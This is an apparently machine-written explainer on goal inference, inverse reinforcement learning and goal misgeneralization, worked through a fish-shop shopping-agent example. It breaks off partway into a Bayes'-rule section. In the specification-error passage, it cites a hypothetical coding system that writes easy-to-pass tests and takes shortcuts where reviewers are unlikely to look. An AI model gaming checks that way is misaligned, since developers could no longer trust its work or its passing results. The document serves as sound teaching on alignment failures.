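# How an agent can infer the wrong goal from accurate but sparse signals

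## The small-fish example and the ideas it needs

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do and say. People do it constantly, and software that orders groceries or books meetings has to do it too, because hardly any users have written down all their preferences. The inference can be wrong even when all the evidence is true. For example, an agent that has seen a person buy and enjoy anchovies and sardines may conclude that this person likes small fish. That conclusion is sensible and fits everything the agent has seen, but it may still be wrong.

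The mistake is easy to count in an invented shop that sells 100 fish products. Of these, 25 are small fish, such as anchovies, sardines, sprats and whitebait. Only 5 of the small fish products are tinned, and the other 20 are fresh, frozen or smoked. The remaining 75 products are bigger fish, such as cod fillets and tuna. One customer likes only the 5 tinned small fish. A software agent places this customer's weekly order based on three earlier purchases: a tin of anchovies, a tin of sardines, and the same anchovies again.

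The agent concludes that the customer likes any small fish. It now favours 25 products, 20 of which the customer does not want. If the agent spreads its orders evenly over the 25, four in five deliveries will be unwanted products such as fresh sprats or frozen whitebait. Yet the purchase records were correct, and the customer does like both products in them.

| Products | Number | Worth to the customer | Worth according to the agent |
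|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned small fish | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Other small fish | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Bigger fish | 75 | 0 | 0 |

### Signals, rewards and inference

An agent's *principal* is the person whose goals it should serve, here the customer. A *signal* is anything the principal does or says that carries information about what they want, such as a purchase, a star rating or an answer to a question. A signal is *accurate* if it matches the principal's preferences and the agent reads it correctly. A set of signals is *sparse* if it covers only a small part of what the agent can bring about. The three purchases are accurate but sparse, since they cover only 2 of the 100 products.

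The last two columns of the table are *reward functions*, rules that give each state or outcome a number for how good it is. The customer's function and the agent's agree on 80 of the 100 products. But an agent that maximises reward orders the products its own function rates highly, and 20 of those 25 ratings are wrong. Errors on a fifth of the products therefore make four fifths of the orders wrong.

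In *reinforcement learning*, the reward is set first and the agent learns its behaviour from it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A programmer could train the shopping agent with a reward of 1 for every tin of small fish and 0 for anything else. The agent would try various orders, and training would make the rewarded ones more frequent. But somebody has to know the right reward for all 100 products beforehand.

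*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works in the other direction, from behaviour to reward. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes the usual picture, in which the method models the human as a reinforcement learner with their own reward function, tries to infer that function from what the human does, and then maximises it. In the shop, this means taking candidates such as "values tinned small fish", "values any small fish" and "values cod", and checking whether a customer with each reward function would have made the three purchases. This rules out "values cod". Each of the other two is a *consistent goal*, one that agrees with every signal received so far. The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. To act on a single goal, the agent has to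 pick one member of that set, and whatever makes it prefer one consistent goal to another is its *inductive bias*.

The procedure assumes that people act effectively to get what they want. Without some link like this between wants and actions, we could not infer anything about what someone wants from a tin in their basket.

Researchers use "reward" and "value" almost interchangeably here, but the terms differ in reinforcement learning. An outcome's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes what it is likely to lead to. De Font-Reaulx objects that IRL, as people commonly practise it, recovers values, which they then call rewards. The difference doesn't affect the shop example, because the table scores each product once and leaves out whatever might follow from eating it.

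### False, misread and sparse signals

Suppose the customer's flatmate had ordered fresh sprats through the same account. The record would then include a purchase that is no evidence of the customer's tastes, and an agent that started buying fresh fish because of it would be reasoning correctly from faulty evidence. This is a *specification error*, meaning that the signal itself rewards or reports something the principal does not want. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which developers want good code but reward a coding system according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. The system learns to write efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look.

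An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a shopper called Ben picks a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. The choice is the same in both cases, so an agent that looks only at the choice and assumes people know what they are picking up will conclude that Ben wants anchovies, which may be false.

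Information about beliefs and tastes from outside the choice helps here. Bayesian theory-of-mind models, developed by the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, treat an action as the product of a desire and a belief and find the pair that best explains it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agent already has good grounds to think Ben hates anchovies and puts the chance that he wants them at 1 in 100, and that a shopper after tuna picks up anchovies by mistake 5 times in 100. If tuna is the only other thing Ben might want, he is about five times as likely to have picked up the anchovies by mistake as to have wanted them, so the agent should leave them off next week's order.

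The fish customer is in neither position. The customer made the purchases personally and knew what was in the tins, and the agent rightly took each purchase as a sign of liking that product. Checking the three records against the receipts, or confirming what the customer believed at the till, would reveal nothing about fresh sprats. The signals are true and the agent has read them correctly, but they cover too little. The rest of the discussion concerns this failure.

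*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, gives another example of this problem, in which a chatbot schedules meetings for a user. Before COVID-19, the user met people only at restaurants, so the chatbot learned to schedule meetings at restaurants rather than wherever the user preferred. Every past booking accurately recorded what the user wanted at the time, and either goal would have led to the same bookings. The pandemic was a *distinguishing situation*, one in which goals that have so far led to the same actions lead to different ones. In the fish shop, the first such situation is the first week in which the agent considers products other than the two familiar tins.

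### What the agent knows and what it has to guess

De Font-Reaulx's paper gives a compact notation for the same gap. A value is a pair ⟨*o*, *v*⟩, where *o* is an outcome and *v* is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore have values about things they have never considered. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it by running away from one. A person's pairs together make up the function *V*, and the pairs the person can communicate make up a subset, *S*. The agent builds its own model of the person, *V′*, and acts to maximise it.

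*V′* can match *V* on every signalled value and still assign any number to an outcome outside *S*. In the shop, *V* has 100 entries, and the purchases so far have put 2 of them into *S*. The agent's *V′* is correct on those 2. Of the 98 entries it had to guess, it got 78 right (the three remaining tins and the 75 bigger fish) and 20 wrong. Checking *V′* against *S* would reveal none of these 20 errors.

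De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the entries outside *S* the *value generalization problem*, and distinguishes it from Ben's case, which is known by the older term underdetermination. An agent faces the value generalization problem even if it interprets every action correctly. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent that can influence more outcomes needs correct values for more of them. If the shopping agent could only reorder the two familiar tins, it would never make a bad purchase, even with the same mistaken belief about small fish. That belief can lead to bad purchases once the agent is allowed to buy anything in the shop.

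In 2023 de Font-Reaulx entered the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest on goal misgeneralization and on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised $100,000 in contests and described the prompts as very open-ended. The entry, "Generative Theory of Mind and the Value Misgeneralization Problem", won a final prize of $5,000, according to de Font-Reaulx's CV, and the organisers published the list of winners that July. It considered the extreme case of an agent with arbitrary capability. Such an agent would need the principal's preferences over every outcome it could cause, which is far more than anyone can communicate. An appendix classified the sources of misalignment in a formal scheme.

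A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, listed de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind* as a poster in the same year, and the 2025 paper has that title. By then "misgeneralization" had become "generalization", and most of the argument was about a proposed solution, which is to infer a person's unseen values from their reasons for the values they have shown.

### Goal misgeneralization

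The wider term, goal misgeneralization, comes from research on trained agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that has learned to maximise a reward *R*, the intended objective, and then acts in an environment that differs from its training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, *R′*, the behavioural objective. In the paper's best-known experiment, an agent was trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the end, and it still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else. The first version of the paper used the term "objective robustness failure". A later version adopted the present name, which Rohin Shah had proposed.

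"Appearing to optimise" needs some pinning down, because almost any behaviour looks purposeful to a generous observer. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent does. One is a mixture of *agents*, each pursuing some reward function. The other is a mixture of *devices*, meaning policies that follow a rule without optimising anything. Each mixture gives some probability to the observed sequence of actions, τ. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the sequences it produces,

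P(τ | agents) > P(τ | devices).

Suppose the shopping agent places ten orders, all for small fish. If it is seeking any small fish and chooses evenly among 25 products, each order has a probability of 1/25. If it is a device that picks blindly from the whole shop, each has a probability of 1/100. Over ten orders, the evidence favors the first explanation by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. Even if "any small fish" had started with only a thousandth of the weight among possible goals, it would still be about a thousand times more likely than the blind device. The agent is clearly pursuing a goal, but it is the wrong one, since the customer wants, on average, only two of the ten deliveries. A full calculation would need a complete list of goals and devices with a weight for each, and Langosco and colleagues concede that this quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

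*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition, which covers any learning system. It starts with two sets of parameter values for a model that perform equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. Which of the two a training run produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. The result counts as goal misgeneralization if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything, so it can be applied to a shopping program without settling whether the program can want things.

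The capability condition excludes ordinary breakdowns. An agent that crashed on reaching the frozen section, or filled the basket at random, would also have generalized badly, but nobody could identify the goal it was pursuing. The shopping agent meets the condition because it can find and buy tinned small fish, and does so in about one order out of five.

Both papers warn that a capable agent with a wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues point out that it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The shop example is mild by comparison. An agent choosing at random would pick something the customer likes 5 times in 100, while the agent with the wrong goal does so 5 times in 25, so the wrong goal is four times better than no goal. The warning would apply only if the 20 unwanted products were harmful, for example because the customer is allergic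 to something in them.

### Disagreement over the labels

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two possible sources of misalignment. The specification, meaning the reward function or training data that developers use to shape a system, may be incorrect, which results in specification gaming. Or it may be underspecified, so that several goals fit the training data but differ on new data, which can result in goal misgeneralization. The shopping agent is an example of the second, since its three data points are correct but fit more than one goal.

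The distinction between misspecification and misgeneralization is not always sharp. The same document uses the hypothetical coding system as an example of both, first because its reward favours changes that go into use even when they have subtle faults, and later because "write good code" and "get changes deployed" both fit what the system saw in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also separates the two, but says that misspecification is often due to under-specification. Under-specification therefore leads to misgeneralization in one paper and to misspecification in the other.

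The failure is even harder to classify when the agent uses IRL, because such an agent has two parts. An inferrer turns the purchases into a reward function, and an optimiser uses that function to choose what to buy. The failure looks like misgeneralization if we focus on the inferrer, which drew a rule from correct data, but the rule fails on new products. It also looks like a specification error, because the optimiser was given a function that rewards buying fresh sprats and did what the function rewarded.

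Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. When a reward is misspecified, the model behaves in a way nobody intended but still scores highly on the reward function. When a goal misgeneralizes, the model scores poorly on the reward it trained on because it is pursuing something else. In the shop example, the result of this test depends on which reward function counts as the real one, which is the point in dispute. If the agent orders each of its 25 favoured products once, it scores 25 out of 25 on the inferred function, which indicates misspecification, but 5 on the customer's, which indicates misgeneralization. They call the ambiguity of IRL analogous to the one behind goal misgeneralization, but don't say the two are the same.

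A third possible label is "mistake". Google DeepMind's scheme separates misalignment from mistakes, in which the system did not know that its output would do harm. Its example is a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. The shopping agent's error is arguably a mistake too, since nobody told it about the sprats. However, the scheme counts a failure as misalignment when the cause lies in the system or its training, and the agent has an internal rule, "buy any small fish", that shapes every order it places. The rule will lead to the wrong purchase again next week, whereas the joke went wrong once through bad luck.

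On balance, "goal misgeneralization" seems the better name for what the shopping agent does as a whole. Shah and colleagues wrote their definition for any learning system, and *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied their paper, says that the phenomenon does not depend on reinforcement learning. Calling the case a specification error also suggests the wrong repair, because the customer's three purchases are correct and only need to be supplemented with more examples. The optimiser's point of view is still useful in practice because engineers can often read an inferred reward function. They could challenge a line that gives fresh sprats a 1 before the first order goes out, provided that somebody thinks to ask the customer about fresh sprats.

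## Why a sparse signal leaves many goals open

"Any small fish" is only one of many wrong goals that fit the customer's three purchases. This is partly because the purchases cover just two products, and partly because a purchase is weak evidence of how the customer compares that product with the others. A more varied shopping history would cover more products, but each purchase could still have several explanations.

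### Products with no signal

Suppose the customer either likes or dislikes each of the 100 products, and the agent assumes nothing else. A goal is then a list of 100 likes and dislikes, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. The purchases determine the entries for tinned anchovies and tinned sardines. The other 98 entries could each be a like or a dislike, so 2⁹⁸ lists (about 3.2 × 10²⁹) are still consistent with the purchases.

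One of these lists gives the customer's true tastes, and another is "any small fish". A third contains only the two familiar tins and all the tuna. Most of the lists look random and nobody would ever guess them, but they all fit every purchase.

A signal about a new product halves the number of lists that fit. The customer's third purchase was the same anchovies, so it ruled out none. Even if the customer bought the same two tins every week for ten years, 2⁹⁸ lists would still fit.

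Without further assumptions, the agent can learn nothing from the two tins about whether the customer likes fresh sprats. Half of the remaining lists include sprats among the products the customer likes. If the agent treats all lists as equally likely, the chance that the customer likes sprats is therefore one half, as it was before the first purchase. It would still be one half even after accurate signals about the other 99 products. Such an agent would never conclude that the customer likes small fish, but it also couldn't learn anything about an unfamiliar product.

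To get from tins to sprats, the agent has to assume some link between products. For example, it could assume that the customer likes or dislikes whole groups: tinned small fish, other small fish and bigger fish. There are then only 2³ = 8 possible goals, and four of them fit the purchases:

- tinned small fish only
- all small fish
- tinned small fish and bigger fish
- everything in the shop

The agent has narrowed 3.2 × 10²⁹ consistent goals to four without learning anything more about the customer. It can now correctly infer that the customer likes the three tins they have never bought. It still can't tell whether the customer likes sprats, because only two of the four goals include them.

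A cruder grouping would also settle that question, but with the wrong answer. Suppose the agent sorts the products by size alone, into 25 small fish and 75 bigger ones. It starts with four possible goals, and two fit the purchases: "small fish" and "every fish". Both include fresh sprats, so the agent becomes certain that the customer wants them. It is wrong because the true goal was not among the four. If the customer then truthfully said that they dislike sprats, none of the goals would fit, and the agent could at least tell that its grouping was wrong.

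All of these counts are for yes-or-no tastes. If a product's worth can be any number, a single product without a signal leaves infinitely many reward functions open.

### What a choice reveals

A choice alone doesn't prove that someone likes what they chose, though so far we have treated each purchase as proof that the customer likes the product. If someone has anchovies for supper instead of chicken, we know only that they like anchovies at least as much as chicken. This rules out their liking chicken and disliking anchovies, but they could still like both, dislike both, or like only anchovies. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which an agent moves from location A to location B. It may like B, or it may dislike A.

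On this weaker basis, the fish count becomes 2⁹⁸ + 1. Suppose the customer has to buy something every week and always picks one of the best options available. If they choose anchovies one week and sardines another from the full range of 100 products, no product is worth more to them than either of these. All 2⁹⁸ earlier lists still meet this condition, and so does the list in which the customer likes nothing, because every purchase would then be equally good.

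If a goal fits the purchases, a broader goal that adds more liked products also fits, because everything the customer bought still counts as liked. For example, "any small fish" is "tinned small fish" with 20 products added. This customer's purchases can never rule out the broader goal as long as the shop has at least one of the five tins in stock. Purchases like these can rule out a goal that is too narrow, such as "only anchovies", but not one that is too broad.

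### Ng and Russell's condition

Most behaviour involves a series of choices, each of which affects what the person can do next. Researchers usually model it as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of:

- a set of states the person can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and the action
- a reward function
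- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any state.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states the condition for the simplest case, a person who takes the same action, a₁, in every state. That policy is optimal if and only if

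(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is a column listing the reward for each state. P₁ is a table of transition probabilities for action a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ is the corresponding table for action a. I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The result is a column with one number for each state, and none may be negative.

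To see where the formula comes from, let V be the column of state values for someone who always takes a₁. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, which is the right-hand part of the condition. The whole condition is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV. In every state, a₁ must lead, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those that action a leads to. The current state's reward drops out because the person receives it whatever they do next. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition in the same way.

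A two-state version of the fish example shows what the condition can and cannot rule out. The customer's cupboard contains either tinned small fish, worth *t* a week, or fresh small fish, worth *f*. Action a₁ orders tins and the other action orders fresh fish. The order always arrives the following week, so both rows of P₁ are (1, 0) and both rows of the other action's table are (0, 1). The customer always orders tins, and γ is 0.9.

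A customer who has tins now and keeps ordering them receives *t* every week, which is worth *t*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*t* in total. A customer who has fresh fish now receives *f* this week and *t* from next week on, which is worth *f* + 9*t*. In both states the condition becomes 10*t* − (*f* + 9*t*) ≥ 0, or *t* ≥ *f*.

| Goal | *t* | *f* | *t* − *f* | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned small fish only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
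| Any small fish | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Fresh small fish only | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |

The agent here has far more information than three receipts would give it. It knows what the customer would do in every state and that the customer never makes a mistake. The goal "any small fish" is still consistent with all of this information.

A reward of zero satisfies the condition in every problem, because setting R to 0 makes the left-hand side 0, and the condition only requires that it not be negative. If nothing matters to a person, no choice is worse than any other, so every policy is optimal for them. The same is true if every state has the same reward.

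The pairs with *t* ≥ *f* make up the feasible reward set for this policy. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, and the condition removes one triangular half of it. In larger problems, each comparison between actions is likewise a linear inequality that cuts away part of the space of rewards, and a new observation can only make further cuts.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study how this set shrinks when several people with the same goal demonstrate it imperfectly. Each demonstrator has a limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward but not a reward that is equal everywhere. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set if ε is less than α/N, where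 N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited and α is the share of the new demonstrator's behaviour that falls outside those pairs.

For example, suppose someone else in the customer's household has the same tastes and places half their orders for the three tins the customer has not yet tried. Then α = 0.5 and N = 2, so the set shrinks if ε is below 0.25. One reward function that fitted the old purchases gives 0.5 to each of the two familiar tins and 0 to everything else. Under that function, the newcomer earns an average of 0.25 per order, but would earn 0.5 by always ordering anchovies. The shortfall of 0.25 exceeds the limit, so the new evidence again rules out a goal that was too narrow. It does not rule out the goal that is too broad, a reward spread evenly over all 25 small fish, because the newcomer, like the customer, buys only products that this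 function rates as highly as any other.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Only some of this ambiguity matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two types. *Representational* ambiguity comes from how we write rewards down. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes the units or the starting point but never the best action. For example, four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as states with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The paper also puts constant rewards in this category, because no experiment can rule them out. *Experimental* ambiguity remains when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed.

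The fish error comes from experimental ambiguity, which Amin and Singh's method of comparison makes easy to check. They rescale every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and prove that two functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match. The customer's function and the agent's already run from 0 to 1 and differ on 20 products, so no change of units turns one into the other. The agent has not seen a situation that would distinguish them, such as a week when the tins have sold out and the shop offers only fresh sprats and a chicken dish. If chicken is worth 0.5 to the customer, they will take the chicken, whereas someone who likes any small fish would take the sprats.

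Amin and Singh illustrate the same problem with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to *x* allows. The agent's behavior in one maze isn't enough to tell which is true. Its behavior after the walls are rearranged shows that *y* is rewarding, and a third arrangement shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away.

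Amin and Singh also measured how badly a single environment can mislead a learner. They simulated 100 mazes of 10 by 10 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's complete optimal policy in one maze and chose a reward function consistent with it, using a standard rule based on Ng and Russell's work. They tried a range of settings for the rule, and even with the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, over half the value of the best square. The policy was accurate and complete, so the errors came from the ambiguity and from the rule for choosing among the consistent functions.

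Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards can instead depend on the move from one state to the next, there is another harmless change, *potential shaping*. We pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The person gains the discounted potential of each state they enter and gives up the potential of each state they leave.

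Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, ..., nearly all of this cancels. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Ng and colleagues in 1999 and note that it holds for any transition probabilities.

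Suppose the customer orders a tin one week and eats it the next. Ordering is worth 0 and eating is worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 the plan is worth 0.9. Now let the state of having an uneaten tin have a potential of 1, and every other state a potential of 0. Ordering earns 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and eating earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the plan is still worth 0.9. The original function describes someone who enjoys eating fish and the shaped one describes someone who enjoys acquiring tins, but both people would place the same orders.

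Shaping cannot explain the fish error because it never changes which policies are optimal. Ordering fresh sprats every week would be optimal under the agent's goal but not under the customer's.

### How much depends on the model of behaviour

An agent that learns from behaviour needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions follow from their rewards. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity about those rewards remains under the three most common models, assuming that the model is correct and that the agent knows the person's complete policy.

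The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. *Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes by assuming that people can take any action but are more likely to take better ones. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. In the *maximum causal entropy* model, people maximise their reward plus a bonus for more random choices.

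| Behavioural model | What the complete policy reveals about the same environment |
|---|---|
| Optimal, and sometimes takes each of the best actions | Which policies are best, but usually not how the others rank |
| Optimal, but may never take some of the best actions | Not even which policies are best |
| Boltzmann rationality | How all policies rank |
| Maximum causal entropy | How all policies rank |

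The fish customer belongs in the second row. They buy two of the five tins they like and ignore the other three, so a product's absence from the record doesn't mean that they dislike it. The agent cannot tell whether the customer avoids sprats or never got round to buying them. Skalse and Abate conclude that, in general, ambiguity is not a problem under the standard models if the agent uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. That is reassuring only if the agent sees every best action or can measure how often the person takes each action. The agent can therefore make the fish error even if the shop doesn't change.

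Under Boltzmann rationality, missing purchases are evidence about the customer's goal. Suppose β is 5 and the customer makes a fresh choice from all 100 products each week. If they like only the five tins, about 2% of their orders will be for other small fish. If they like any small fish, about 78% will be. A long record could separate the two goals. Three orders are too few to measure these frequencies, though they can shift the odds for an agent that weighs consistent goals by probability.

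But the agent would be relying on the model as much as on the customer's purchases. Somebody who buys the same tins out of habit, or has never noticed the fresh fish counter, would also have no sprats in their purchase record. Skalse and Abate find that an agent using the Boltzmann model can be wrong about β and still rank policies correctly. A correct ranking is not guaranteed if the agent is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

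### When the environment changes

The guarantees disappear when an agent learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Skalse and Abate prove this for changes in either the transition probabilities or the discount factor. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1. If the transition probabilities differ at all, reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. Even a tiny change in the discount factor has the same effect, unless the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

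A tiny change can matter so much because it can produce outcomes that never occurred in the old environment. Suppose the fish shop always delivers exactly what people order. The reward for "ordered tins, received sprats" then has no effect on behaviour, so a reward function could set it to 1,000 or −1,000 and still fit. Now the shop starts to replace 1 order in 100 with sprats. Tins are worth 1 to the customer and sprats are worth 0, so an order for tins is now worth 0.99. Under the two reward functions, it would instead be worth 10.99 or −9.01. An agent with the first would prefer the new policy to the old one, and an agent with the second would stop ordering tins.

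This worst case depends on extreme rewards. If the agent could assume that every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, an order for tins would be worth between 0.99 and 1, and the substitutions would hardly matter. That assumption would not help with the original fish error, because both reward functions there already stay between 0 and 1.

Potential shaping can also become harmful when transition probabilities change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, point out that behaviour can then change, even though Skalse and Abate state that shaping is safe under any transition probabilities. The two claims are compatible because they concern different types of reward function. Skalse and Abate's rewards depend on the current state, the action and the next state, whereas Rawat and Rust's depend only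 on the current state and action, so their shaping term contains an average over next states based on the old transition probabilities.

In the earlier example, the shaped reward for ordering a tin was 0.9 because a tin always arrived. Suppose deliveries go missing and the cupboard stays empty. A reward that depends on the tin's arrival correctly falls to 0, but one that depends only on placing the order stays at 0.9. Ordering for ever then appears to be worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, although the customer never gets any fish.

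Changing the discount factor can lead an agent to the wrong choice even when the reward depends on the full move. Suppose the customer could instead have a snack worth 0.7 immediately. With γ = 0.9, the tin is the better choice under both the original and the shaped rewards. With γ = 0.5, the tin is worth only 0.5 to the customer, because they have to wait a week to eat it. But an agent that kept the old shaped rewards would still value the order at 0.9 and pass up the snack.

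IRL can still be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project by Barnes and colleagues that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Recommending routes on roads that people already use is close to the favourable case, in which the agent has plenty of data and applies the reward in the setting where it was learned. The fish agent, by contrast, has seen only three purchases and would use the reward it inferred to order things the customer has never bought.

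### When the reward can be identified exactly

Rawat and Rust explain why even perfect knowledge of behaviour is not enough to identify the reward function. In Boltzmann-type models, the relative frequency of two actions determines the difference between their Q-values but not their overall level. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function contains |S| × |A| numbers, but a policy contains only |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Behaviour therefore provides one number too few for each state, even if the agent already knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

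One solution is to know the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. In the fish shop, the anchor could be leaving without buying anything, with a reward of 0. There are now 101 options, so their frequencies give 100 independent numbers, exactly enough to determine the rewards of the 100 products. With β = 5, a customer would buy a particular tin worth 1 about 148 times as often as they left with nothing, and a particular pack of sprats worth 0 exactly as often as they left with nothing. The agent could calculate the correct rewards from these frequencies.

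Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If going home empty-handed is really worth −0.5, because the customer then has no supper, the agent will overestimate every product by 0.5 and still predict purchases in the shop perfectly. The error appears only when the agent compares fish with something outside the shop. If it knows that a chicken dish is worth 0.2, it will wrongly recommend fresh sprats, which it values at 0.5 but which are really worth 0.

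Another solution is to assume that the reward depends on only a few features, but this can also go wrong. Suppose the agent assumes that a product's worth is one number for being small plus another for being tinned. It knows that the customer likes tinned anchovies and, in this version, has also learned that they do not like fresh sprats. The only values that fit are 0 for being small and 1 for being tinned. If the shop also sells tinned tuna, the agent will order it. The agent has found a unique reward function from accurate signals, but it has replaced one wrong goal, "any small fish", with another, "anything in a tin".

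Observing the person in more than one environment reduces the guesswork about their tastes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that this can identify the reward when people's choices include the kind of randomness in the maximum entropy model. The learner has to observe behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. Rawat and Rust add that two environments still leave a constant undetermined, which is harmless for the reason Amin and Singh give.

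Amin and Singh prove a stronger result for a learner that can design any environment and see the person's optimal policy in each. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error it will accept. They consider this much control unrealistic. Someone would have to change the person's entire environment repeatedly, and the person would have to respond optimally every time.

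Tastes that change over time make the problem harder. Shehab and colleagues consider a person whose reward function may differ at every step. Even if the learner knows the person's exact policy, it can pick any value for each state at each step and find a reward function consistent with that policy. To choose among these functions, they look for one that changes as rarely as possible, which their efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find, or one that needs the fewest features. Both criteria are reasonable assumptions about people, but someone whose tastes change every week would not satisfy the first.

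Kim and colleagues try to recover the full set of rewards that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour would leave feasible, rather than choose a single reward. They show that imperfect demonstrators can be enough, even if none is close to optimal, provided that their demonstrations together rule out every reward function under which the optimal demonstrator would do badly. But even a perfectly recovered set would include a reward that is equal everywhere, so they need additional ways to select a useful reward from it.

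An agent does not always need to know the whole reward function. Rawat and Rust cite recent economics research showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Similarly, in the fish shop, the customer likes tinned anchovies according to all 2⁹⁸ lists, so the agent can safely order another tin. The customer likes fresh sprats according to only half of the lists.

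## Why the learner settles on a goal that is too broad

The purchases fit many goals, so they don't by themselves explain why the agent picked a broad one. "Tinned small fish" fits the three purchases just as well as "any small fish" does. The agent's preference between the two depends on what it expected before the first purchase and on how it thinks the purchases came about.

### Bayes' rule with four goals

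Bayes' rule separates these two influences. The agent starts with a *prior*, which gives each goal a probability before any signals arrive. It multiplies each of these probabilities by a *likelihood*, the probability of the signals if that goal were the true one. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives its *posterior*, the probability of each goal after the signals.

Suppose the agent considers only four goals, with made-up priors:

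| Goal | Products it includes | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Tinned anchovies only | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tinned small fish | 5 | 0.2 |
| Any small fish | 25 | 0.4 |
| Any fish | 100 | 0.3 |

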